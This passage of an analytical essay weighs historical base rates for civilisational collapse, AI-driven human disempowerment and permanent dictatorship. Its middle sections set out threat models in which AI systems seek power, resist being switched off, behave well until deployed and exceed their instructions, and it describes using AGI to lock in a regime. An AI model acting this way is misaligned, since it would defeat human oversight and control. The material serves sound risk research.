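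There are reasons to expect modern countries' fates to be closely linked. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the Covid pandemic both spread through international connections. In *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick discusses the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's point that interdependent complex societies now cover the planet and compete with each other. A country that slowed its growth to avoid a future collapse would risk domination by a rival. But Scheffer suggests that modern technology and economic cooperation may make states more stable, since countries can help each other through crises that would once have ruined one of them.

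Neighbours also matter for recovery. When a society collapsed in the past, people nearby still had seeds, tools and skills, and survivors could trade with them or move in with them. Nobody could do this after a collapse that affected the whole world equally. So regional history probably makes recovery look somewhat easier than it would be after a global collapse.

### A regional collapse and a plague

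The Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States collapsed and recovered several times. They farmed maize, and their largest buildings were, apart from earthworks, the biggest in the present-day United States and Canada until Chicago's skyscrapers. Crises struck around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time, the population, the maize harvest and the towns shrank, and violence increased. *Resilience* reports that each recovery was slower than the one before.

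After the crisis of 1285, farmers left the Mesa Verde area for good, but Pueblo communities survived elsewhere and still exist. This was a collapse without recovery if we follow the place, but a migration if we follow the people. Survivors of a global collapse, however, might have nowhere better to go.

The three earlier recoveries are weak evidence that recovery is reliable. By the 0.1 standard used above, even three independent recoveries would be compatible with a 54% chance of failure each time. These three were not really independent, because they involved the same people in the same region, and the slowing suggests that the odds were getting worse.

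*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) suggests that populations became more resilient when they faced setbacks more often. This is compatible with the previous finding, since a society might learn from a drought and still exhaust its soil. But if resilience comes from practice, a global civilisation that has never collapsed has had no practice at recovering from collapse.

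The Black Death killed an estimated 23% to 60% of Europe's population but left the survivors' surroundings intact. European civilisation did not collapse, and some historians think the plague helped bring about the industrial revolution. They argue that survivors had up to twice the resources per person, and that the shortage of workers raised wages and encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines.

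Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from collapse, notes that this theory is controversial. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains had disappeared within a century. Another objection is that the plague struck much of Europe, but the industrial revolution began only in Britain. Even if the theory is wrong, the plague shows that a society can lose a large share of its people and carry on.

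It is less clear that a modern society could do the same. An expert told Rodriguez that some researchers expect the economy to collapse if 40% or more of people die or stop working, although she could not find a written source for this. Medieval Europe may have lost more than that, but most Europeans grew food close to home, while modern cities depend on fuel, spare parts and fertiliser from distant countries. A nuclear war would also damage fields, tools and buildings, which the plague left intact.

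### Would survivors rebuild?

Bostrom and Ord have argued briefly that survivors would very probably recover from most collapses. MacAskill takes a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Rodriguez made the argument in much more detail, but MacAskill advised her on that work, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

In the worst case, the survivors would have to stay alive as foragers, return to farming and then industrialise again. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, is most confident about the first step. She thinks extinction within a generation would be very unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, and fairly unlikely after one that killed 99.99% and left 800,000 alive. She would put the chance of extinction above 50% only if the population fell to somewhere between 80,000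 and 8,000.

Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Imagine eight million people in 800 groups of 10,000, where each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 3,000, assuming each group's fate is independent of the others'. That assumption matters because a long winter across the whole planet would threaten every group at once. With 80 groups of 100,000 people instead, the chance of extinction would be 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

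Healthy, well-equipped people can still die in a strange place if they don't know how to live there. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. However, Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them already know how to live without modern supply chains. Baum imagines a future with no subsistence farmers, where a collapse that people could survive today might kill everybody.

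The last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, and within a few thousand years people had invented farming independently in several parts of the world. This is also encouraging, because it suggests that inventing farming doesn't require much luck once the climate is suitable.

An industrial revolution has happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That may not mean it was a fluke, because ideas and goods already travelled around the world, and other countries copied Britain before they could industrialise independently. Some historians also think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising. Song China had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century, when the dynasty fell. Other historians think Britain had a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

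One case can't settle the argument. Rodriguez shows that estimates of how long industrialisation would take in a rerun of history depend heavily on how lucky we think Britain was. If people had an even chance of industrialising as soon after taking up farming as they did, she would expect it to take about 10,000 years the next time. If the chance was only 10%, she would expect about 90,000 years.

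### Racing against extinction

Rodriguez then asks whether people would rebuild industry before some natural disaster wiped them out. Her figures fit a simple model in which either event could happen in any year with a constant probability. If recovery takes *T* years on average and natural extinction takes *M* years on average, then

P(recovery) = M / (M + T)

The table applies this formula to four recovery times. Each column treats one of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds as the actual rate of natural extinction.

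| Average time to recover | Extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| 33,000 years | 30% | 73% | 96% |
| 300,000 years | 4% | 22% | 74% |

The survival record supports optimism about recovery, because it suggests that survivors of a collapse would have a long time to rebuild before a natural disaster killed them. It can't bound the rate at which civilisation collapses. Rodriguez uses the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, which gives the rate of 1 in 870,000, and puts the chance of recovery at 97% or more. The bound from our own species' record gives lower odds if recovery is slow. In either case, the true rate of natural extinction could be well below the bound, which would make recovery more likely.

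Rodriguez reaches such high odds partly because she expects people to industrialise between 3 and 90 times as fast as before. She gets this range by multiplying several rough guesses. The most important guess is that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, would make recovery 5 to 10 times as fast. She calls this very speculative. Without that guess, the range would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so rebuilding could take nearly twice as long as industrialising did the first time.

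The formula also assumes that people will recover if they survive long enough. A permanent obstacle to recovery would break that assumption, however low the rate of natural extinction. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and when she published it more than two years later, she said she had become more worried about stagnation. Baum and his colleagues were also less optimistic than Bostrom and Ord in a more detailed 2019 study of humanity's long-term prospects.

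### What could make a collapse permanent?

Bostrom thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not rebuild. He suggests three possible reasons. The catastrophe might destroy a resource that recovery requires, or humanity's gene pool might degenerate irreversibly. People might also discover a weapon so easy to make that small groups could bring down any civilisation, and the knowledge of how to make it might never be erased.

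The genetic explanation looks weak unless very few people survive. Rodriguez points out that about ten million Ashkenazi Jews living today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This population has higher rates of several inherited diseases but still grew rapidly. An easily made weapon would be a much better explanation because it would threaten every new civilisation, but history has no example of one.

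Lost knowledge is a more familiar problem. People on the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans largely stopped building in concrete after the Romans and didn't master it again until the nineteenth century, even though they still had the Pantheon as an example. Skills can fade in small populations because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small population has few exceptional pupils to make up for the loss.

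Rodriguez replies that the survivors would have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But written instructions don't guarantee that a skill will survive. Europeans largely stopped making concrete in the Middle Ages, even though copies of the Roman architect Vitruvius's instructions survived. Books may be enough to teach hygiene and crop rotation, but surgery and precision engineering depend more on practice with someone who already has the skill.

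Fuel and metal are easier to judge, because we know roughly what would be left. Miners have already taken much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach, but survivors could melt down scrap from ruined cities, so metal might even be easier to get than it was the first time. A single surface coal mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. People could also make charcoal from wood. A lack of fuel so seems unlikely to prevent one recovery if the collapse came soon, but MacAskill worries that we are burning the accessible coal that a later recovery would need.

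Climate change is a more serious threat, because farming began only after the climate became warm and stable. Rodriguez later became more pessimistic, mainly because she came to think that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. The repeated invention of farming would then be poor evidence that survivors could farm again.

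### Could civilisation collapse again and again?

Civilisation might also recover repeatedly but collapse each time before reaching technological maturity. Baum, drawing on the researcher R. D. Loper, suggests a great solar storm every few centuries as a possible cause. Loper proposes that a civilisation with electrical technology would have only the time between two such storms to protect its equipment or settle other planets. This cycle would occur only if the storms destroyed civilisations, and existing studies don't suggest that they would. Baum adds that several different hazards could together sustain a cycle, so no single hazard would have to cause every collapse.

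Bostrom argues that the longer a cycle of collapse and recovery lasts, the more likely something is to end it. If each new civilisation had a 10% chance of reaching maturity, the chance of 20 in a row failing would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The odds could also change from one civilisation to the next. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. A long series of collapses would therefore be more likely to end in permanent collapse or extinction than to continue indefinitely.

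Bostrom also asks why we live in the first technological cycle if civilisations usually collapse and recover many times. Suppose that history will contain either one cycle or ten, each with the same number of people. If we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from everyone who lives in any cycle, our chance of being in the first is 100% with one cycle but only 10% with ten. Living in the first cycle would then favour a single cycle by ten to one. That cycle could still end in either extinction or a successful transition to maturity, so this is not reassuring.

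The reasoning has the same weakness as other arguments from our place in history. People in the first cycle will find themselves there however many cycles follow, so it is unclear why they could infer anything about the future from their position. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, also questions whether our own time is typical, as such arguments assume, given how quickly population and technology have changed in recent decades.

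### Which part of the risk does history constrain?

History is most informative about how often states end, but our sum depends instead on the rate at which a global civilisation collapses. The lifespans of ancient states hardly constrain that rate unless we can measure how closely modern countries' fates are linked.

The evidence about recovery is stronger for some steps than for others. To illustrate, suppose that after a global collapse humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, a 99% chance of farming again if it does, and an 80% chance of then industrialising again. The chance of full recovery is

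0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 78%

This leaves a 22% chance of no recovery, nearly all of it from the last step. History provides fairly good evidence for high probabilities at the first two steps, if the climate stays suitable for farming. For the last step, the only precedent is a single industrial revolution, and how much it depended on luck is disputed.

If global civilisation had a 1% chance of collapsing per century, raising the chance of reindustrialising afterwards from 50% to 99% would lower the risk of an unrecoverable collapse from 0.5% to 0.01% per century. The historical record suggests that recovery is more likely than permanent failure, but it isn't enough to determine which of these two risk figures is closer to the truth.

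## What evidence bears on permanent human disempowerment?

Permanent disempowerment, unlike a collapse of civilisation, might not show up in figures for population and trade, because people could lose control of their future while their numbers and incomes kept rising. Humanity as a whole has never lost control in this way, so the evidence is indirect. It is mostly arguments about how AI could cause such a loss and comparisons with groups that lost control to others.

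### What people would lose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that for disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. People can hand decisions to a machine without being disempowered. For example, a government that lets an AI system set its tax rates still has control if it can judge the results, overrule the system and replace it.

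People could meet both conditions and still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get basic necessities, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose the economy grows 100-fold while the share that people direct falls from 100% to 5%. People would then control five times as much wealth as now, but something else would decide what happened to the other 95%. Population, life expectancy and output could all be higher than ever in the year the loss became permanent, and that year would still add to humanity's survival record.

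Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls.

### AI systems that seek power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for an AI takeover by 2070 into six claims:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.
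2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
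6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each claim's probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of the six numbers. Small changes to each number can therefore change the product a lot. Six probabilities of 60% give 4.7%, while six of 70% give 11.8%. Carlsmith estimated about 5% in 2021 and raised this to more than 10% a year later, while warning that such numbers are unstable. His estimates are also lower bounds on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a takeover could happen even if one of the claims were false.

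A system that plans well may seek money, computers and protection from being switched off because they are useful for almost any goal, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup, as such a system might.

People might use such a system even if they knew it was dangerous. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns, but would seize power if they saw a good chance. When a pandemic comes, governments will badly want their help, and politicians and companies that refuse it will lose to rivals that accept it. So people might give the chimpanzees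 more and more influence.

They also might not know, because a system that understands what its testers are looking for can behave well until it is in use. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a more capable system.

AI systems that seek power may fail to get it. Carlsmith lists many obstacles, such as computer security, the cost of computing power, and the need for people or robots to do physical work. People would also have AI tools to help them detect and resist a takeover. Governments might respond to early accidents with bans or international agreements. Accidents did lead some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith thinks this kind of correction could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but it would be less likely to work if AI capabilities advanced very quickly.

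A takeover could be rapid, but the argument doesn't assume that it would be or that a single system would win. Humans have power over chimpanzees even though no one person or institution rules the world. The argument treats existential catastrophe as a separate, sixth claim because disempowerment need not amount to one. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems taking power against people's wishes, and accepts that people might one day rightly choose to share power with them.

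### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but mainly because institutions depend on them. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. The table shows how AI could weaken this dependence.

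| Source of influence | Why it has worked | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Companies need workers, who then decide what to buy | AI does the work, so people earn less and have less say over what companies produce |
| Taxes | States need productive citizens, so educating them and giving them a voice pays off | Most revenue comes from AI profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let protesters overthrow a government | Automated forces and surveillance replace them |
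| Votes | Voters choose politicians, and human officials carry out the policies | Elections continue, but AI systems write and apply laws that few people understand |
| Culture | Ideas need human followers, so those that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI systems can spread ideas whatever their effect on people |

Countries that rely on oil revenue provide some evidence for the second row. Their governments depend less on taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this makes them less responsive to their citizens. But the effect isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they show only part of what might happen if a state didn't need people at all.

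If people noticed the problem, they could use the state to protect themselves, for instance by taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would prevent poverty but make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect them either. English landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs.

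Competition makes it harder to keep humans in control. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure in war and trade. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping human disempowerment, although they think people can still intervene.

The argument rests on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. Permanence is also harder to establish than a loss of influence. The incentives in the table explain why people might give up power, but voters who still had some could decide to take the rest back despite the economic cost. The loss would be permanent only if they waited until they could no longer take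 it back.

### Does there have to be a decisive moment?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

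Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have destroyed public trust, household devices are easy to hack, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and countries that no longer trust one another go to war.

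Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which needs no final shock and could happen in a booming economy. Kasirzadeh expects the collapse to be worse than earlier ones because the world is now much more interconnected. Interconnection explains why the collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, the point where humanity failed. A gradual loss of influence could fit this description if we date the catastrophe to the moment people could no longer realistically reverse the loss.

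The distinction also affects what we can learn from a period without disaster. Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal shock starts at 0.01% and grows by 20% a year as society becomes more fragile. Society would have a 99.7% chance of surviving the first ten years, but less than an even chance of surviving 40. Someone who assumed the yearly chance was constant would be far too reassured by the first ten years.

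### Small groups that conquered empires

Human history may offer a base rate for takeovers. Some people who worry about AI point to three conquests in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Each began with only a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and troops. If they could succeed, an AI system might also be able to take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

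Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, describes how Pizarro, with only 168 men and 67 horses, ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 stationed nearby.

We can't calculate a success rate from these three successes because we don't know how many attempts to count. The rate would be 100% if there were three attempts and 1% if there were 300. The choice of cases is partly defensible, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and weren't picked from a long list of similar empires. But a fair count would have to include small expeditions that failed and countries that resisted, such as Japan, which faced much better-armed Western powers in the 1850s and modernised without losing its independence.

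Historians also disagree about why the conquerors won. Macmillan mentions their boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the empires, which brought the Spaniards local allies. Smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital and greatly weakened its army. If disease was decisive, the conquests are weaker evidence of what a modest advantage in technology or strategy can achieve. Afonso's success in Asia didn't depend on disease, but he captured ports rather than whole civilisations. The safest conclusion is that a small force can sometimes win when its opponents are divided or already in crisis.

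An AI takeover could be harder than the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs because people have a chance to design AI systems, test them in advance and switch them off. But it could also be easier, because people may find AI systems useful enough to let them run things like food supplies and armies, which the Aztecs didn't let the Spaniards do.

### Peoples who lived on under foreign rule

Whether disempowerment is permanent depends on what happens after a conquest. Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America to illustrate relative disempowerment. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, because modern tools help artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience. Yet these cultures remain marginal in countries that other people largely run. In a record of which peoples survived, they would count as successes.

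To get a base rate for recovery, we would need to know how often colonised societies regained self-rule. The rate would be much lower if we counted peoples instead of territories. Most former colonies are now independent countries, but Mexico's independence in 1821 did not restore the Aztec state, and many peoples now live as minorities in countries that colonists founded.

Bengal's history shows how hard it is to tell at the time whether disempowerment is permanent. The East India Company, a private trading firm, gained control there after the Battle of Plassey in 1757. After 143 years of foreign domination, an observer in 1900 couldn't have known that British rule would end in 1947.

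Such recoveries may make humanity's prospects look better than they are. Colonial rulers usually needed local workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could strike, refuse to pay or mutiny. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an AI-run economy might need none of them. Rebels could also appeal to the conscience of people in the ruling country, and we don't know whether anything similar would work on AI systems. But people can shape how AI systems behave before giving them power, whereas colonised peoples had no say in how their rulers' minds developed.

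### Apes and extinct hominins

Someone who predicted 200,000 years ago that chimpanzees would still be here today would have been right, but nothing in the chimpanzees' long survival record indicated that another species would come to control their future.

Humans now largely control the fate of the seven other living species of great ape, and every other hominin species is extinct. If we count each species separately, 100% of our close relatives lost control or died out. But these cases are not independent, because they all involve the rise of *Homo sapiens*. If we treat that rise as a single trial, the result is compatible with any chance of this outcome above 10%, by the same 0.1 standard that gave the bounds on extinction.

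The class also looks different if we include other pairs of species. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A more intelligent species doesn't always dominate a less intelligent one, and we chose humans as the example because they became dominant. Even human dominance may not be due to intelligence alone. A single person without tools or education could easily do worse than a chimpanzee in the wild, so much of our power must come from culture, technology and cooperation. AI systems could have these too, but the comparison with apes doesn't show how quickly they would acquire them.

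Carlsmith thinks it matters more that people can influence almost every stage of building an AI system, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. How much this helps depends on how well developers can control what their systems end up pursuing. The fate of the apes is a good reason to be careful about creating more capable agents, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that care is to fail.

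### Technologies that left people in control

Optimists usually compare AI with earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under human control. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should continue to control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

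*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a technology from using it. Researchers may develop new AI methods quickly, but companies then have to turn these into products, and people have to change how they work. The paper therefore expects the largest economic and social effects to take decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't measure how useful the products built on it are. If change is this slow, institutions have time to find and correct problems.

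The record of earlier technologies is encouraging but short. If we count 20 general-purpose technologies, none of which took control away from people, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 11% by the 0.1 standard. If we count only five, it could be as high as 37%. We can reasonably believe the chance is far lower for something like electricity, because we understand why a power station can't make plans. But that confidence comes from knowing how electricity works, so we can't extend it to AI just because AI is also a general-purpose technology.

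Critics object to comparing AI with past technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* instead compares creating humanlike machine minds to sharing the Earth with another intelligent form of life, as humans last did with the Neanderthals. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Kulveit and colleagues argue on economic grounds that calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may do both and leave no more complex work for people to move into.

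AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a different objection. The group expects AI systems to begin improving themselves in a repeating loop within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting systems would be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. If this is right, the slow spread of past inventions is a poor guide to AI's. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case if self-improvement stalls, or if real-world experiments and construction slow it down.

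AI use has spread fast. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cites more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, about three years after its release. But AI can have many users without running a power grid or an army, so this doesn't refute the claim that the deeper changes will be slow.

Slow change is also more reassuring about a sudden takeover than about a gradual one. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence through the ordinary adoption of AI, as one institution after another stops needing them. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give people time to prevent this, but only if they recognised what was happening and were willing to make the necessary sacrifices. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that the case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as job losses. Those laws might be among the first defences against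 a gradual loss of influence.

### Measuring human influence

Population and output can't reveal disempowerment, so researchers have begun to propose other measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of output that AI produces, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. For politics and culture, they suggest measuring the complexity of laws and the share of popular content that people create. They don't say which values would mean people had lost too much influence.

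Familiar statistics such as wages might give little warning of disempowerment. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be compatible with both a safe future and the early stages of disempowerment.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a mathematical measure of people's power to achieve their goals, which an AI system could try to increase. As side effects, the system might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let them pause it, or widen the gap between its power and theirs. The widening gap resembles relative disempowerment, since people could gain power in absolute terms while AI systems gained much more. The paper doesn't examine people's power over one another, which is a large part of politics.

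The best data so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found some in which the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving users' values. Users seemed to follow these scripts word for word, and some treated the assistant as an authority. Among users who gave feedback, who may not be typical, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, for uncertain reasons. These findings show that some people readily hand over decisions. They don't show that humanity is losing the ability to take those decisions back, since a person who relies too much on an assistant can usually stop.

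Evidence from military AI may be especially important, because armed forces can protect or overthrow every other institution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military settings, which researchers would need before they could measure a trend.

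### AI incidents as precursors

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had exceeded their instructions. Some incidents affected real computer systems outside the companies. No agent came close to disempowering humanity, so the incidents are relevant only as possible precursors.

Carlsmith had predicted that weaker systems would show problems of this kind before stronger ones became dangerous, and called such events warning shots. Examples would include deceiving people, escaping from a test environment or gaining unauthorised access to resources. The 2026 disclosures are some evidence that useful AI systems can act in ways nobody intended, but much weaker evidence about whether such behaviour could grow into a takeover.

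How far these incidents should change our minds depends on how likely they would have been if AI were not on course to become uncontrollable. Suppose you thought they had a 90% chance of occurring if AI was on that course, and a 60% chance if it wasn't, because new software often misbehaves. Seeing them would then multiply the odds that AI is on that course by 1.5, which would raise a starting estimate of 20% to about 27%.

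We can't estimate a base rate for disempowerment from these incidents. To calculate even the rate of incidents, we would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted, define an incident consistently, and have some assurance that the companies had found them all. We would then need the chance that an incident leads to a permanent loss of control, which we can't get from any past case. Companies did detect and disclose these incidents, which is evidence that people can still catch some failures of this kind, but they may have missed others.

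Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not lead to a solution. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments still haven't stopped climate change. A developer might also correct an AI system's behavior without correcting its goals. For example, punishing a system for lying could teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. A future fall in incidents could therefore mean that AI systems had become safer, or better at predicting what people would notice.

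## Can past events tell us how likely a permanently flawed future is?

Humanity could stay in control of its future and still waste most of it. A dictator might take over the world permanently, or a free and wealthy society might build a serious moral mistake into its laws and never notice. History looks like a better source of base rates here than it was for AI takeover, because dictators and moral mistakes have been common. But past dictators grew old and had foreign enemies, and a permanent dictatorship might have neither problem.

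### What makes a future flawed?

Bostrom describes two kinds of flawed realization. In an unconsummated realization, technology matures but never does much good. In an ephemeral realization, a good start doesn't last. An unconsummated future might contain a small population scraping a miserable living in a ruined ecosystem while machines that could help them stand idle. A less obvious case is a civilisation full of minds that are much less happy than they could have been.

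Bostrom imagines that a good start could fail if humanity split into factions that could never reunite. The factions might then race each other to colonise space and use up most of its resources on the way.

Judging whether a future is flawed requires a view about what makes life worthwhile, while checking whether humanity is extinct or its technology has stopped improving does not. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was in fact dismal.

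*Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. It recommends studying the risks separately from the ethics. Researchers could estimate the probability of a specific outcome, such as a permanent world dictatorship, and leave readers to decide how bad it would be. But to estimate the probability of flawed futures in general, they would need some view of value to decide which futures to include.

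### Why dictatorships have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the worst regimes were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

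*80,000 Hours' Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his explanation that these regimes either lost a war or softened when a new leader took over. New leaders softened them partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better. A totalitarian state could hide this from its future leaders only by cutting them off from the outside world, and it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this problem because it would have no rivals.

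The table adds two other causes that have ended regimes, and shows how technology might remove each one.

| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Stalin's and Mao's successors relaxed their rule | Much longer lives, or AI systems that keep following the leader's wishes |
| Outside rivals | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany | World government, or weapons that make defence much easier than attack |
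| Revolt | Romanians overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Mass surveillance, automated armies, or citizens designed to be loyal |
| Economic failure | The Soviet economy stagnated before 1991 | Better planning, and no richer country to compare with |

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how rulers could deal with several of these at once using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. The rulers would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give the AGI control of the army and police. They would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy it. Because its goals might gradually change as it learns, they would also reload the original version from time to time to check the later ones. MacAskill, who retells the argument in Forethought's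 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

Such a regime might not look oppressive. MacAskill thinks a dictator who could design the next generation's preferences would not need to spy on people, because they would sincerely support the regime.

Removing most of the causes would not be enough. Suppose each of the four causes in the table ended regimes at a rate of 1% a year. Regimes would then last 25 years on average, and eliminating three causes would extend this only to 100 years. For regimes to last a million years on average, the combined rate from all remaining causes, including any nobody has thought of, would have to be only one in a million a year.

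MacAskill replies that rulers wouldn't need to achieve this immediately. They could use ten secure years to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling. If it stayed at 10% per period, the regime would have a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The outcome depends on whether rulers would get better at holding power faster than new threats appeared. Past rulers also used their power to gain more and never achieved this kind of lock-in, though they didn't have AGI.

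Even people who take lock-in seriously find it hard to argue for rigorously. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his case that this century could decide humanity's future, and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

### What the records of autocracies leave out

Political scientists have better data on ordinary autocracies, but the data cover short periods. The statistics in Milan Svolik's book on dictatorships run from 1946 to 2008. Levitsky and Way (2022) compare the survival of revolutionary and other regimes over about 60 years. As with the 300-year regime discussed earlier, we can hardly use records this short to distinguish a permanent regime from one that would last for centuries and then fall.

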